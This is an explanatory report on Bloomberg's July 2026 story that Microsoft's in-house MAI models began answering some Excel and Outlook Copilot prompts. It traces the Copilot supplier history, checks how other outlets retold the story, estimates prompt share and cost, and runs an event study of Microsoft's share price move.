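# Bloomberg's July 2026 report that Microsoft's own MAI models were answering Excel and Outlook prompts

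## Which AI models ran inside Excel and Outlook before July 2026?

Bloomberg's *Microsoft replaces OpenAI, Anthropic with own AI in some apps* (July 7, 2026) reported that Microsoft's own AI models were completing tens of thousands of requests a week in Excel and Outlook. Both programs had previously relied more heavily on models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Microsoft has been its investor and partner since 2019. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, makes the Claude models. Microsoft's own models have the prefix MAI, for Microsoft AI, the division that builds them. Excel and Outlook users reach all of these models through Microsoft 365 Copilot.

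### What happens to a request

Microsoft 365 Copilot is Microsoft's paid AI assistant for work. It is built into Excel, Outlook, Word, PowerPoint and Teams, and people make requests in ordinary language. In Excel it analyzes data, writes formulas and builds tables and charts. In Outlook it summarizes long email threads and drafts replies. Microsoft (2023) gave sample requests for each program on its product blog, including "Give a breakdown of the sales by type and channel. Insert a table" for Excel and "Summarize the emails I missed while I was out last week" for Outlook.

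Each of these is a prompt, a request that a user or a program sends to an AI model. The model produces the reply. It consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which its developers adjust during training on vast amounts of text until the model can produce useful text. Copilot is the software around the model. In its launch announcement, Microsoft (2023) described an engine that connects language models to the Office programs and to the customer's own emails, files, chats and calendars. When someone asks for a summary of last week's emails, Copilot finds the messages that person has permission to see and sends them to a model with the request. The model's summary then appears in Outlook. Microsoft can therefore replace the model without changing the rest of the product.

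Models process and produce text as tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. Bloomberg describes the token as the unit of consumption for AI computing, and AI companies usually set their prices by the token. A prompt with forty emails attached uses far more tokens than a one-line question, so two prompts can differ widely in cost.

Routing means deciding which model gets a prompt. A company can route by type of task, such as sending all requests for slides to one model, or it can let software choose for each request or leave the choice to the user. Excel had all the parts of such a system by January 2026, but in its first years Copilot had few models to choose from.

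### OpenAI first, then Claude

Microsoft announced Copilot on March 16, 2023. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft introduces AI-powered Copilot across Microsoft 365 apps* (2023) described it as combining business data with GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. Microsoft said it used "LLMs, including GPT-4" (large language models), which left room for other models. Still, when Microsoft added Anthropic as a second supplier two and a half years later, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Partners With OpenAI Rival Anthropic on AI Copilot* (2025) called Copilot "predominantly driven by OpenAI" up to that point. The Information, a technology news site, wrote that Microsoft had for years primarily used OpenAI for the new features in Word, Excel, Outlook and PowerPoint.

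At launch, Microsoft presented Copilot in Excel as a way to explore data without changing it. Sumit Chauhan, who runs the Office applications, later explained in Microsoft's *Copilot's agentic capabilities in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint are generally available* (2026) that the models of the time were not powerful enough to operate the programs, so Copilot could answer questions about a document but did poorly when asked to edit one.

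By mid-2025, customers were complaining to Microsoft that Copilot had too many bugs and did a poor job of taking over work in Excel and PowerPoint. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarized The Information's later account of what followed. Charles Lamanna, then a Microsoft president, proposed to chief executive Satya Nadella that Microsoft pay Anthropic for its models. Lamanna said the idea was "heresy" at the time, since Microsoft could already use OpenAI's models at no extra cost. Demonstrations persuaded Nadella, because Anthropic's models did better at the math in Excel and made better-looking slides. Lamanna also argued that building Copilot around one company's model for too long would "bake in too much dependence on that model's behaviors."

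The Information had reported the plan in September 2025, before Microsoft announced it. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Will Use Anthropic Models in Office 365 Copilot* summarized that report, which said Microsoft would blend Claude with OpenAI's technology in Word, Excel, Outlook and PowerPoint. People involved in the plan rated Anthropic's newest models higher for difficult jobs, such as automating financial work in Excel and making slide decks to a user's instructions. The two accounts agree on the reason, but both come from people on Microsoft's side of the deal and reached the public through the same outlet. They are good evidence of what persuaded Microsoft's managers, but weaker evidence of how large the difference in quality was.

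Microsoft's September 24 announcement was narrower than the plan. Microsoft offered Claude in Researcher, a Copilot tool that compiles long reports from the web and a customer's files, and in Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own AI tools, but not in Excel or Outlook (Microsoft, 2025). Customers had to opt in, and OpenAI's latest models continued to power Copilot.

Five days later, Microsoft released the first features that handed whole pieces of Office work to a model, and it divided them between the two suppliers. According to Microsoft's *Vibe working* (2025), Office Agent, which made PowerPoint presentations and Word documents from a chat, ran on Anthropic's models. Agent Mode in Excel started out on OpenAI's models, although financial work in Excel was one of the reported reasons for buying from Anthropic. A user could ask Agent Mode for, say, a full visual analysis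 of a sales table, and it would choose formulas, add sheets and draw charts, then fix errors until the results passed its checks. Microsoft measured its accuracy at 57.2% on SpreadsheetBench, a public set of spreadsheet tasks.

Claude became an option in Excel during the public preview of Agent Mode. Microsoft's Excel blog described a "Try Claude" button beside the default OpenAI models. By January 27, 2026, when Agent Mode came to the desktop version of Excel, a menu had replaced the button. A post by Microsoft employee tmobrien (2026), *Agent Mode in Excel is now generally available on desktop*, listed the choices as OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Auto. Auto was the default, so unless users chose a model themselves, Copilot tried to pick the best one for each request. The reasoning was that some models suit fast, structured problems and others suit tasks that need explanation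 or several rounds of work.

Microsoft also stopped asking most business customers to opt in to Anthropic's models. Independent analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) found that the models had been on by default for commercial customers since January, except in the European Union, the United Kingdom and European Free Trade Association countries, where administrators had to turn them on. Copilot used Claude Sonnet for general queries and the larger Opus for structured queries and deep reasoning. It did not include Haiku, the smallest and cheapest of Anthropic's three model sizes.

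The other Office programs followed in the spring. Microsoft added a menu of OpenAI and Claude models to PowerPoint between early April and early May, according to its notice to administrators, *Choose your AI model when editing presentations in PowerPoint*. It announced the same for Word by late May in a second notice, *Anthropic models available when editing Word documents* (2026). On April 22, Microsoft made direct editing Copilot's default in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. By Microsoft's count, the number of times each Excel user tried Copilot per week had risen 67% over the preceding month. Direct editing takes more work from a model than answering a question, because the model has to plan several steps and check them.

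The trade publication IDM reported in *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default* that Claude became the default in Excel and PowerPoint in May. If so, the typical Excel request in the weeks before Bloomberg's report went to Anthropic, at least where administrators allowed it, rather than to OpenAI, which had supplied Copilot from the start.

Much less is documented about Outlook. The Information reported that Outlook would be among the programs using a mix of OpenAI and Anthropic models, and Bloomberg's source said in July 2026 that it had relied on both. But the announcements about choosing a model concerned Excel, PowerPoint and Word. Anthropic's *Collaborate with Claude across Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook* likewise mentions only Excel and PowerPoint as programs where Copilot customers can use Claude. The Outlook product in that title is Anthropic's own add-in, which customers install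 separately from Copilot. It is therefore unclear how Microsoft divided Outlook's prompts between OpenAI and Anthropic, and it is harder to tell what share MAI models took over in Outlook than in Excel.

### Microsoft AI and its seven models

Microsoft AI, the division that develops the company's own models, has as its chief executive Mustafa Suleyman, who joined Microsoft from the startup Inflection in 2024. By spring 2026, the division also housed the company's attempt to build AI well beyond human ability, which Nadella and Suleyman called its "superintelligence effort" in *Announcing Copilot leadership update*. On June 2, 2026, the division announced seven models at Build, Microsoft's annual developer conference. *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman, 2026) describes the family, in which "Flash" marks a model designed for speed and low cost.

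| Model | What it does |
|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Works through problems in text step by step before it answers |
| MAI-Code-1-Flash | Writes and edits software code |
| MAI-Image-2.5 | Makes pictures from a description and edits existing ones |
| MAI-Image-2.5 Flash | Does the same for large volumes at lower cost |
| MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | Turns recorded speech into text in 43 languages |
| MAI-Voice-2 | Reads text aloud in 15 languages and can imitate a voice from a short sample |
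| MAI-Voice-2-Flash | Cheaper, faster speech for voice assistants; "coming soon" in June |

Only the first two could plausibly answer a question about a spreadsheet or an email. The larger, MAI-Thinking-1, has about 1 trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026). It is a "sparse mixture of experts," which means that much of the model is divided into many blocks, called experts, and only a few of them do any calculation for each token. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model takes up. The active number roughly determines how much computing each token requires, so it has more to do with running costs.

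MAI-Code-1-Flash has 137 billion parameters in total, of which 5 billion are active. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* (2026) gives the total. The Build keynote, published as Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), gives the size as "just 5B parameters," and Suleyman's post specifies that these are the active ones. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash model card*, for the model's successor, lists both figures, 138 billion in total and 5 billion active. By either measure, MAI-Code-1-Flash is about a seventh the size of MAI-Thinking-1. Both models can take in up to 256,000 tokens at once, which Microsoft AI equates to a 600-page document.

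The division built the two models for different work. It describes MAI-Thinking-1 as a model for demanding business tasks, mathematics and programming, and has compared it with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. MAI-Thinking-1 was not yet in wide use in June, when the keynote speaker said there was "plenty more work to do" to get it into production. Its public preview had opened by August 12. MAI-Code-1-Flash went into service on the day of the announcement. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) describes it as a fast, inexpensive model for everyday programming in GitHub Copilot, a separate Microsoft assistant for software developers. Microsoft AI trained it to use fewer tokens on simple requests and more on hard ones. About 10% of individual users in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's program for writing code, got it first, some through an Auto setting like the one in Excel.

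Microsoft AI compared MAI-Code-1-Flash with Claude Haiku 4.5, which is smaller than any Claude model Microsoft 365 Copilot offered. Copilot's Claude options were all larger models, even for a request as small as adding a column of totals. A cheap model with 5 billion active parameters could fill that gap, but the model card lists only programming as an intended use, not spreadsheets or email.

At Build, Microsoft AI said that its MAI image models were live in PowerPoint and that its transcription model was coming to Teams. In the keynote, it also mentioned a MAI model it had tuned for spreadsheet work in Excel and compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but did not indicate that customers' prompts were going to it. Seven weeks later, in *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026), Microsoft AI disclosed that it had made its Excel model by training MAI-Code-1-Flash further. By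 then, Bloomberg had reported that MAI models were running in both Excel and Outlook.

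## What did Bloomberg report, and how did other outlets retell it?

Brody Ford's Bloomberg article has fewer than 400 words. Its new information is the weekly prompt count and Microsoft's earlier, heavier reliance on OpenAI and Anthropic, both from the same unnamed person. Most of the rest is background from the month before. The Malaysian newspaper The Star republished the full text, and Bloomberg may have since revised the version on its own site.

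### Who stands behind each claim

Bloomberg called its source "a person familiar with the work" and granted the person anonymity to discuss an internal matter. It did not say whether the person worked at Microsoft, or whether they had seen usage figures or only heard about them from a colleague. A Microsoft spokesperson declined to comment. The Excel part of the report has held up, since Microsoft AI confirmed on July 23 that a MAI model was running in the live product.

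The only person the article names is Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. In June he had said, "We pay a lot of money to Anthropic," and that he wanted to "reduce and ultimately eliminate that cost." He had also said that Teams would start using a Microsoft transcription model in the coming months. These remarks are good evidence of what Suleyman wanted in June, but not that Microsoft had moved any Excel or Outlook prompts to its own models, because he was talking about cost and spoke about a month before the article appeared.

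Bloomberg also reported, without citing a source, that Microsoft was looking to reduce its AI costs, that MAI models still accounted for "a small share of overall AI usage," and that the company was making progress towards competitive, cheaper models. Suleyman's comments support the first claim, although he named only Anthropic. Bloomberg extended the cost-cutting motive to OpenAI by pointing out that Microsoft's discount on OpenAI's technology will not last forever.

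The article doesn't say where the "small share" claim comes from. It could come from the same person, or the reporter could have inferred it from the size of Copilot. It is the article's only statement about proportion, so readers have no other way to judge from the article how much had changed. "Overall AI usage" is also vague, since it could mean prompts or tokens and could cover Office alone or everything Microsoft runs.

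The remark about progress is a judgement that the prompt count only partly supports. Sending more prompts to MAI models shows that Microsoft was willing to use them, but not that their quality was competitive, since a company can also choose its own model because it is cheap.

Bloomberg presented only the scale of MAI use in Microsoft's workplace products as new information. At Build, Microsoft AI had already mentioned its image models in PowerPoint and its model tuned for Excel. The Excel model was the best public sign that the unnamed person's account was plausible, because it showed that Microsoft had been preparing a model for this job. Neither Ford nor any of the ten retellings discussed below mentioned the Excel model.

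### What the article leaves out

Bloomberg did not say which MAI model was answering. One of the two plausible candidates was about seven times the size of the other, so which one was used affects both cost and quality. Bloomberg also did not name any features. Summarizing a long email thread is very different from building a financial model across several sheets, and most of the prompts counted could be of either kind.

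Bloomberg also didn't say who the customers were. They might have been ordinary businesses, a small test group, or Microsoft's own employees. It gave no start date, so readers couldn't tell whether the weekly number was rising or had been level for months. It didn't split the prompts between Excel and Outlook, so nearly all of them could have been in one program. Nor did it give a total for either program, so the "small share" can't be converted to a percentage.

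Bloomberg did not explain what its source counted as a prompt. A single edit to a workbook can take several rounds of work, each of which calls a model, so the source could have counted it as one prompt or as many.

### "Replaces" and "starting to replace"

The claim gets weaker as the article goes on. The headline says Microsoft is replacing OpenAI and Anthropic "in some apps," while the opening sentence says it "is starting to replace" them. The person's own account is that Excel and Outlook had relied "more heavily" on the two suppliers before. That describes a falling share, but it doesn't mean that either supplier had been dropped from either program. MAI models could also have been handling some prompts there for a while.

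The opening sentence also refers to "software products like Excel and Outlook," which suggests there are others, but the person's account covers only those two. Bloomberg did mention GitHub Copilot and Teams. However, MAI models were an announced option in GitHub Copilot and had yet to arrive in Teams, so neither is an example of Microsoft moving prompts away from a supplier without announcing it.

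Short business stories often compress details this way, and a careful reader can work out what was meant. The compression caused more trouble once other outlets began summarizing Bloomberg's story.

### Reasons and sources that Bloomberg did not give

The Next Web's *Microsoft starts swapping OpenAI and Anthropic out for its own AI* (2026) appeared the same day. It reported that Microsoft was sending selected tasks to MAI models "where cost or data residency favours them," and credited this to Bloomberg. Data residency means keeping a customer's data in a particular country or region, often because a law or contract requires it. This motive is plausible, given Microsoft's separate default for Anthropic's models in Europe, but Bloomberg's text does not mention it and The Next Web offered no other source. An administrator who took it as fact might wrongly conclude that the MAI models had solved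 a compliance problem. The article also leaves out the main news, since it never mentions Excel, Outlook or the number of prompts.

PYMNTS's *Microsoft Quietly Shifts Thousands of Office Prompts to In-House AI* attributed the story to "unnamed sources," but Bloomberg had only one. This small error matters because two or more people giving the same account would be much better evidence than one.

SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI’s and Anthropic’s AI models* (2026) wrongly said that the unnamed person told Bloomberg that Microsoft had become increasingly concerned about the cost of top models. Bloomberg made that point itself and supported it with Suleyman's public remark, so SiliconANGLE presented something already on the record as a leak from inside the company. It also described the person as familiar with Microsoft's "AI strategy," which sounds more senior than someone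 familiar with "the work."

SiliconANGLE also dropped the words "each week," so its tens of thousands of prompts could be a day's traffic or the total since the models were introduced. It did keep the point that the number was a small fraction of Microsoft's usage, and added that Copilot handles "many millions" of prompts a week. Channel Insider's *Microsoft Shifts More AI Workloads to In-House MAI Models* (2026) gave a similar figure, "millions." Neither outlet named a source for its figure, and neither figure is in Bloomberg's text.

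Channel Insider also credited Bloomberg with reporting that Microsoft "continues to rely heavily on third-party frontier models where they make sense." The heavy reliance is a fairly safe inference from the small share, but "where they make sense" is a claim about how Microsoft chooses between models, which Bloomberg did not make.

### Word in place of Outlook

The clearest factual error was in the Ukrainian edition of the technology site Gagadget. Стецюк, in *Microsoft впроваджує власні AI-моделі в Word і Excel*, reported that MAI models were handling some requests in Word and Excel, citing and linking to Bloomberg's article. That article does not mention Word. Judging by their web addresses, the German, French, Spanish, Polish and Russian editions also replaced Outlook with Word, and only the English edition had Excel and Outlook. The addresses are numbered in sequence, with the Ukrainian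 edition first and the English last, so the error probably spread through translation until somebody caught it.

Six editions thus told their readers about Word instead of Outlook. Those readers would have seen no reason to worry about confidential email, but would have seen one to worry about contracts they write in Word, even though Bloomberg had not reported that MAI models were answering prompts there.

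### Old remarks in new places

Bloomberg followed its sentence about the Build conference with Suleyman's line about eliminating the cost of Anthropic, which it reported he said "at the time." Two outlets took this to mean he said it at the conference. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Moving to Internally Developed AI Models in Office Apps* placed the remark "during the presentation," and Office Watch's *Microsoft quietly swaps the AI inside Excel and Outlook* reported that he said it "out loud at the Build conference."

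Microsoft's AI chief made the remark about paying Anthropic in a Bloomberg interview, which The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI chief says the company wants to “eliminate” what it pays* quoted the week of the conference. The keynote transcript from Microsoft AI contains no remark about what Microsoft pays Anthropic. The setting matters because a company announcing in its own keynote that it plans to stop paying a supplier is a more deliberate act than an executive's answer in an interview. SiliconANGLE and Channel Insider both reported the setting correctly.

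A second mix-up involved the models announced at Build. Bloomberg wrote that, according to Microsoft, one of the seven new models could match the coding abilities of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but did not name the model. Campus Technology named MAI-Code-1. In the keynote, Microsoft AI made that comparison for MAI-Thinking-1, the larger model, which scored about 53% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks. It compared the small MAI-Code-1-Flash with Claude Haiku.

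The confusion is understandable, since the small model scored 51% on the same test. It still matters, because Microsoft developed its Excel model from MAI-Code-1-Flash, and anyone relying on Campus Technology would wrongly think Microsoft had claimed that MAI-Code-1-Flash equaled Opus.

The Decoder's *Copilot goes cheap as Microsoft phases out OpenAI and Anthropic models* made the opposite inference. It warned that Office customers might pay the same price for weaker AI, citing benchmark results in which MAI-Thinking-1 was far behind the leading models. The warning may be justified, but those results are for a model that Bloomberg never connected with Excel or Outlook. The Decoder also wrote that Suleyman had "openly acknowledged this plan," but he had acknowledged only a plan to spend less on Anthropic.

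SiliconANGLE and The Decoder also attributed the match with Opus 4.6 to human or blind testing. In the keynote, the blind comparison by human raters was with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and covered overall quality, while the comparison with Opus was based on the programming benchmark.

The American Bazaar, a news site for Indian Americans, made the most misleading use of old material. *Microsoft replaces OpenAI, Anthropic models with its own AI in Excel, Outlook* (Sunil, 2026) left out Microsoft's refusal to comment and ended with a company spokesperson saying that OpenAI "will continue to be our partner on frontier models." Placed there, the quote reads as Microsoft's answer to the Bloomberg report. The spokesperson had given the statement to the technology site ZDNET, and the accompanying link leads to a story about Microsoft's earlier decision to bring Anthropic into Word and Excel.

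The paragraph before it is just as old. It describes Microsoft as being in talks with OpenAI over a larger stake and continued access to its systems. That was the situation in September 2025, when The American Bazaar mentioned talks on a new deal in its coverage of the Anthropic plan. The two companies had since finished renegotiating. PYMNTS also reprinted a Microsoft statement about using "a mix of models," but noted that it dated from March 2025.

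### Which outlets kept the limits

Bloomberg's text qualifies the story in three main ways: the count is weekly, the share is small, and Microsoft had relied more heavily, but not entirely, on OpenAI and Anthropic. The table shows which of these qualifications each outlet kept and the verb in its headline. It includes *Microsoft is Reportedly Transitioning to In-House AI Models*, a short item from Thurrott, a site that follows Microsoft closely.

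| Outlet or author | Headline verb | Weekly count | Small share | "More heavily" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Next Web | starts swapping out | No | Reworded | No |
| SiliconANGLE | ditching | Count, but not "each week" | Yes | No |
| PYMNTS | quietly shifts | Yes | No | No |
| Campus Technology | moving to | Yes | Yes | No |
| Office Watch | quietly swaps | Yes | Reworded | Yes |
| Стецюк | introduces (in Ukrainian) | No | "Some requests" | No |
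| The Decoder | phases out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Channel Insider | shifts more | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sunil | replaces | Yes | No | No |
| Thurrott | transitioning to | No | Yes | No |

An article's headline doesn't reliably show how accurate its text is. The Decoder's headline used one of the strongest verbs, "phases out," which implies a planned and complete end, but its second and third paragraphs reproduce Bloomberg's limits more exactly than any other retelling. Sunil stayed close to Bloomberg's sentences but lost two of the three limits by cutting a few words. Bloomberg wrote that Microsoft had "relied more heavily" on OpenAI and Anthropic before, while Sunil's shortened version says only that Microsoft relied on them, which makes the change look complete.

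Campus Technology framed the report carefully, despite making two errors about Build. It wrote that Microsoft had replaced "some" models for "selected tasks," and said the report was not notable as a break with OpenAI or Anthropic. Its opening sentence is less careful and presents the change as a move into "large-scale cost reduction," which is hard to reconcile with a small share of usage.

Office Watch, an independent site about Microsoft Office, was the only one of the ten to warn readers about the sourcing. It pointed out that the story rested on a single Bloomberg report and one anonymous insider, and advised readers to treat it as "a direction of travel, not a finished switch." But it also put the change in "the last few weeks," although Bloomberg gave no start date. In complaining that Microsoft had not told users about the change, it suggested that the prompts were reaching MAI models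 through Excel's Auto setting. This was a reasonable guess, but Bloomberg did not mention the setting.

### One source, many articles

All ten outlets credited Bloomberg for the claim about the prompts, and none had its own source for it. PYMNTS contacted Microsoft, which again declined to comment. Channel Insider and Стецюк also cited the technology site TechCrunch, but only for the point that Amazon, Uber, Meta and Accenture were making similar changes or trying to control their own AI spending.

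Some of the retellings may also have drawn on one another. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic "still handle most production traffic inside Copilot," and Office Watch has almost the same sentence, along with a similar line about cheaper models helping Microsoft whether or not customers pay extra. On July 7, SiliconANGLE and Thurrott each added that Microsoft was using its own models despite having asserted that they were less sophisticated than the best outside ones, a line that isn't in Bloomberg's article. The closest statement on record is Suleyman's admission in June, reported by The Next Web, that Anthropic had released two more advanced models since Opus 4.6.

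A search in mid-July would therefore have turned up many articles in several languages that appeared to confirm one another, but the weekly count in all of them came from the one person who spoke to Bloomberg.

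## How large was the change, and can it explain the rise in Microsoft's shares?

"Tens of thousands" of prompts a week could mean anything from 10,000 to nearly 100,000. On its July 29 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported over 30 million paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats, each a subscription for one worker. MAI models therefore answered about one prompt a week for every 300 to 3,000 seats. If those prompts were spread evenly across seats, a company with 1,000 seats would have sent MAI models between one prompt every three weeks and about three a week.

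### The share of all prompts

Microsoft doesn't publish how many prompts people send, so any percentage depends on how often we assume they use Copilot. The table shows the results for three different assumptions.

| Assumed prompts per seat per week | All Copilot prompts per week | Share going to MAI models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 million | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| 10 | 300 million | 0.003% to 0.03% |
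| 25 | 750 million | 0.001% to 0.01% |

Ten prompts a week is two per working day. The 25 in the last row is a rough check based on another figure from the earnings call. Microsoft said that Purview, its compliance software, had audited over 50 billion Copilot interactions to date, up nearly 360% in a year. If both figures describe the running total, about 39 billion of those interactions took place in the past 12 months, or roughly 750 million a week. But an interaction may not be the same as a prompt, and Purview may also audit Copilot products outside Office.

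The seat count is also an imperfect measure of use, because some paid seats belong to people who rarely open Copilot. The other seats cover more programs than Excel and Outlook, so MAI's share of prompts in those two must have been higher than its share of all prompts. If one Copilot prompt in ten came from Excel or Outlook, the middle row would become 0.03% to 0.3%. On the call, Nadella gave growth rates instead of totals. For example, he said that conversations per user had nearly doubled in a year, but not how many there were.

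None of this changes the general picture much. Even with the count at the top of its range, MAI models would have handled 1% of all prompts only if Copilot's users sent no more than 10 million a week in total. That is one prompt every three weeks for each paid seat, which is hard to believe of a product that Nadella said people use about as much as Outlook and Teams.

The count was also small compared with the use of MAI models elsewhere. Nadella said that millions of developers had used MAI-Code-1-Flash in GitHub Copilot. In July, answering Excel and Outlook prompts looked more like a trial than a main use of the models, though that use could grow quickly.

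### What the prompts would have cost

A rough cost estimate needs the number of prompts, the number of tokens in each, and a price per token. Only the number of prompts has any source, so the token counts and prices below are assumptions. The middle column assumes 50,000 prompts of 20,000 tokens each. By Microsoft AI's conversion of 256,000 tokens to 600 pages, 20,000 tokens is about 47 pages, enough for a long email thread or a fair-sized workbook. AI companies usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads, so each price is a blend of the two.

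| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per week | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Tokens per prompt | 5,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Assumed price per million tokens | $1 | $5 | $25 |
| Cost per week | $50 | $5,000 | $250,000 |
| Cost per year | $2,600 | $260,000 | $13 million |

The range is very wide because the three uncertainties multiply, but even the high figure is very small next to Microsoft's revenue. The Associated Press report *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue* (Huamani, 2026) put the company's revenue for the year to June at $331.8 billion. At that rate, Microsoft takes in $260,000 about every 25 seconds and $13 million about every 21 minutes.

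List prices probably overstate what Microsoft saved. It gets much of OpenAI's technology at a discount, according to Bloomberg, and paid nothing extra for it in 2025, so switching a prompt to its own models may not have reduced what it paid OpenAI. In that case, Microsoft saves computing power, since it runs OpenAI's models on its own hardware.

Microsoft pays for Anthropic's models, and PYMNTS reported in September 2025 that Microsoft would buy access through Amazon's cloud service. The price isn't public, but a customer of Microsoft's size can often negotiate a discount from the list price. Bloomberg didn't report how many of the prompts each supplier's models had previously answered, so the saving per prompt could be anywhere from almost nothing, if OpenAI's models had answered them, to something nearer list price, if Anthropic's had.

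Microsoft's own models also cost money to run, so it saves only the difference. Microsoft AI's *Optimizing the frontier* reports that a MAI voice model cut the cost of GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, by up to 89% in Microsoft's call-center software. On the earnings call, Nadella gave a figure of up to 84% for images in PowerPoint. For Excel, he claimed a "significantly lower cost," without a number. If the 89% applied to Excel and Outlook, the middle estimate would shrink from $260,000 to about $231,000 a year. But both percentages are best cases from models that handle speech and pictures, so they are a poor guide to spreadsheets. Any saving would also have to repay what Microsoft spent on training the models.

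### The share price on July 6, 7 and 8

Microsoft's shares closed at $388.84 on July 7, the day of Bloomberg's report (Lincoln, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ:MSFT) Trading Down 1.4%*). One stock-data aggregator put that day's gain at 1.75%, which implies a close of about $382.15 on July 6. Other accounts put it at about 2%, which may be the same figure rounded.

The shares then fell $5.50, or 1.4%, to $383.34 on July 8. That erased more than four-fifths of the previous day's $6.69 gain and left the shares about 0.3% above their July 6 close.

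The July 7 rise added about $50 billion to Microsoft's market value, based on a gain of $6.69 a share and the 7.43 billion shares listed by the data site Equibles. With a 2% gain, the figure would be about $57 billion.

A yearly saving can't be compared directly with a change in market value, because a share price reflects the profits that investors expect over many years. One way to compare them is with the price-earnings ratio, which is the share price divided by a year's profit per share. Lincoln gives Microsoft's ratio as 22.82. At that multiple, an extra $260,000 of profit a year is worth about $6 million in market value, and an extra $13 million is worth about $300 million. The actual rise in market value was more than 160 times the larger figure.

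To justify a $50 billion rise in market value at that multiple, Microsoft would need about $2.2 billion more profit every year. In the middle estimate each prompt costs 10 cents, so Microsoft would have to move about 420 million prompts a week to its own models and save the full list price on every one. That is more than all of Copilot's prompts at ten per seat, and over half of them at 25 per seat. The savings from the prompts Bloomberg reported can't explain the rise. If the report moved the shares at all, it did so by changing what investors expected to happen later.

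### Separating Microsoft's move from the market's

Economists use a method called an event study to estimate how much of a share price move belongs to the company and how much to the market. They choose the period in which the news came out, here a single trading day. Next they estimate the return the shares would probably have made without the news, usually from the return of a stock index. What remains after subtracting that is the abnormal return:

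abnormal return = actual return − expected return

In the simplest version, the expected return is the index's return. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.45% on July 7, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq sinks as AI worries hit chipmakers* (2026). Microsoft's abnormal return was therefore 1.75 − (−0.45), or 2.20 percentage points.

A more careful version multiplies the index's return by the company's beta, which measures how strongly its shares tend to move when the market moves. Lincoln gives Microsoft's beta as 1.13. With that beta, the expected return is 1.13 × −0.45%, or −0.51%, and the abnormal return is 2.26 percentage points.

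The evidence so far supports something particular to Microsoft having happened that day, but that conclusion depends heavily on the benchmark. The table adds two technology indexes and a group of nine software companies whose gains appeared in Barchart's *Stock indexes fall as chip stocks sink and crude soars*.

| Benchmark | Return on July 7 | Microsoft's abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.45% | +2.20 points |
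| S&P 500, adjusted for beta | −0.51% | +2.26 points |
| Nasdaq Composite | −1.16% | +2.91 points |
| Nasdaq 100 | −1.77% | +3.52 points |
| Nine software companies | at least +2.3% on average | −0.6 points or lower |

Microsoft's shares look strongest when compared with the Nasdaq indexes, in which chipmakers weigh heavily. Chip stocks dropped sharply on July 7 after Samsung's latest results disappointed investors, and Reuters reported a 4.65% fall in the main index of American chip stocks. A company could therefore have beaten the Nasdaq indexes that day just because it didn't make chips.

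Software companies are the fairer comparison, and most of those on Barchart's list did better than Microsoft. Workday gained more than 4%, while Thomson Reuters, Atlassian and Intuit each gained more than 3%. Autodesk, ServiceNow and Salesforce rose by more than 2%, and Palantir and Adobe by more than 1%. Relative to this group, Microsoft's abnormal return is slightly negative. The comparison is a little unfair to Microsoft because Barchart listed only companies that rose. An index of all software shares would probably have risen less than 2.3%, which would bring Microsoft's abnormal return closer to zero or make it positive.

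An event study also has to test whether the abnormal return is unusually large for that company. Microsoft's shares had been volatile in 2026. Daily closes in Stock Alarm's *Historical prices* show that the shares gained more than 2% on four of the ten trading days from April 6 to April 17. On June 22, two weeks before Bloomberg's report, they fell 3.2%, according to StatMuse's *Microsoft stock price* (2026).

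The ten April moves have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they scatter) of about 1.8 percentage points. Researchers usually want an abnormal return of about two standard deviations before they treat it as more than chance. Microsoft's 2.2-point lead over the S&P 500 on July 7 was only about 1.2 standard deviations. Ten days is much too short a sample for a proper study, which would normally use several months of abnormal returns. April was also a volatile month, and July 7 would stand out more against a calmer period. Still, a gain of around 2% was not rare for Microsoft that year.

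### Lower future costs, or coincidence?

Some investors may well have read the report as a sign that Microsoft's AI costs would fall. Lincoln listed it among the week's positive news, reasoning that in-house models could reduce those costs and improve profit margins in the long run. On this view, the number of prompts matters much less than Microsoft's willingness to trust its own models with customers' work, because models that can handle a few spreadsheet requests might later handle most of them.

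Investors had reason to care about Microsoft's AI costs. The company expected to spend $190 billion on data centers and other long-term assets in 2026, and Huamani wrote that concern about high AI spending had been growing steadily across the industry. Suleyman had said in June that "many, many people" at the company were each spending millions of dollars on tokens, The Next Web reported. Given these costs, a future saving of $2.2 billion a year is conceivable. Investors wouldn't have needed to be certain of it, because even a modest increase in the chance of a much larger saving could justify the rise in the shares.

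Investors had already had a month to react to the new models and to Suleyman's plan to stop paying Anthropic, which weakens this explanation. The only new number in Bloomberg's report was small, and it could even have disappointed investors who had expected Microsoft to move faster.

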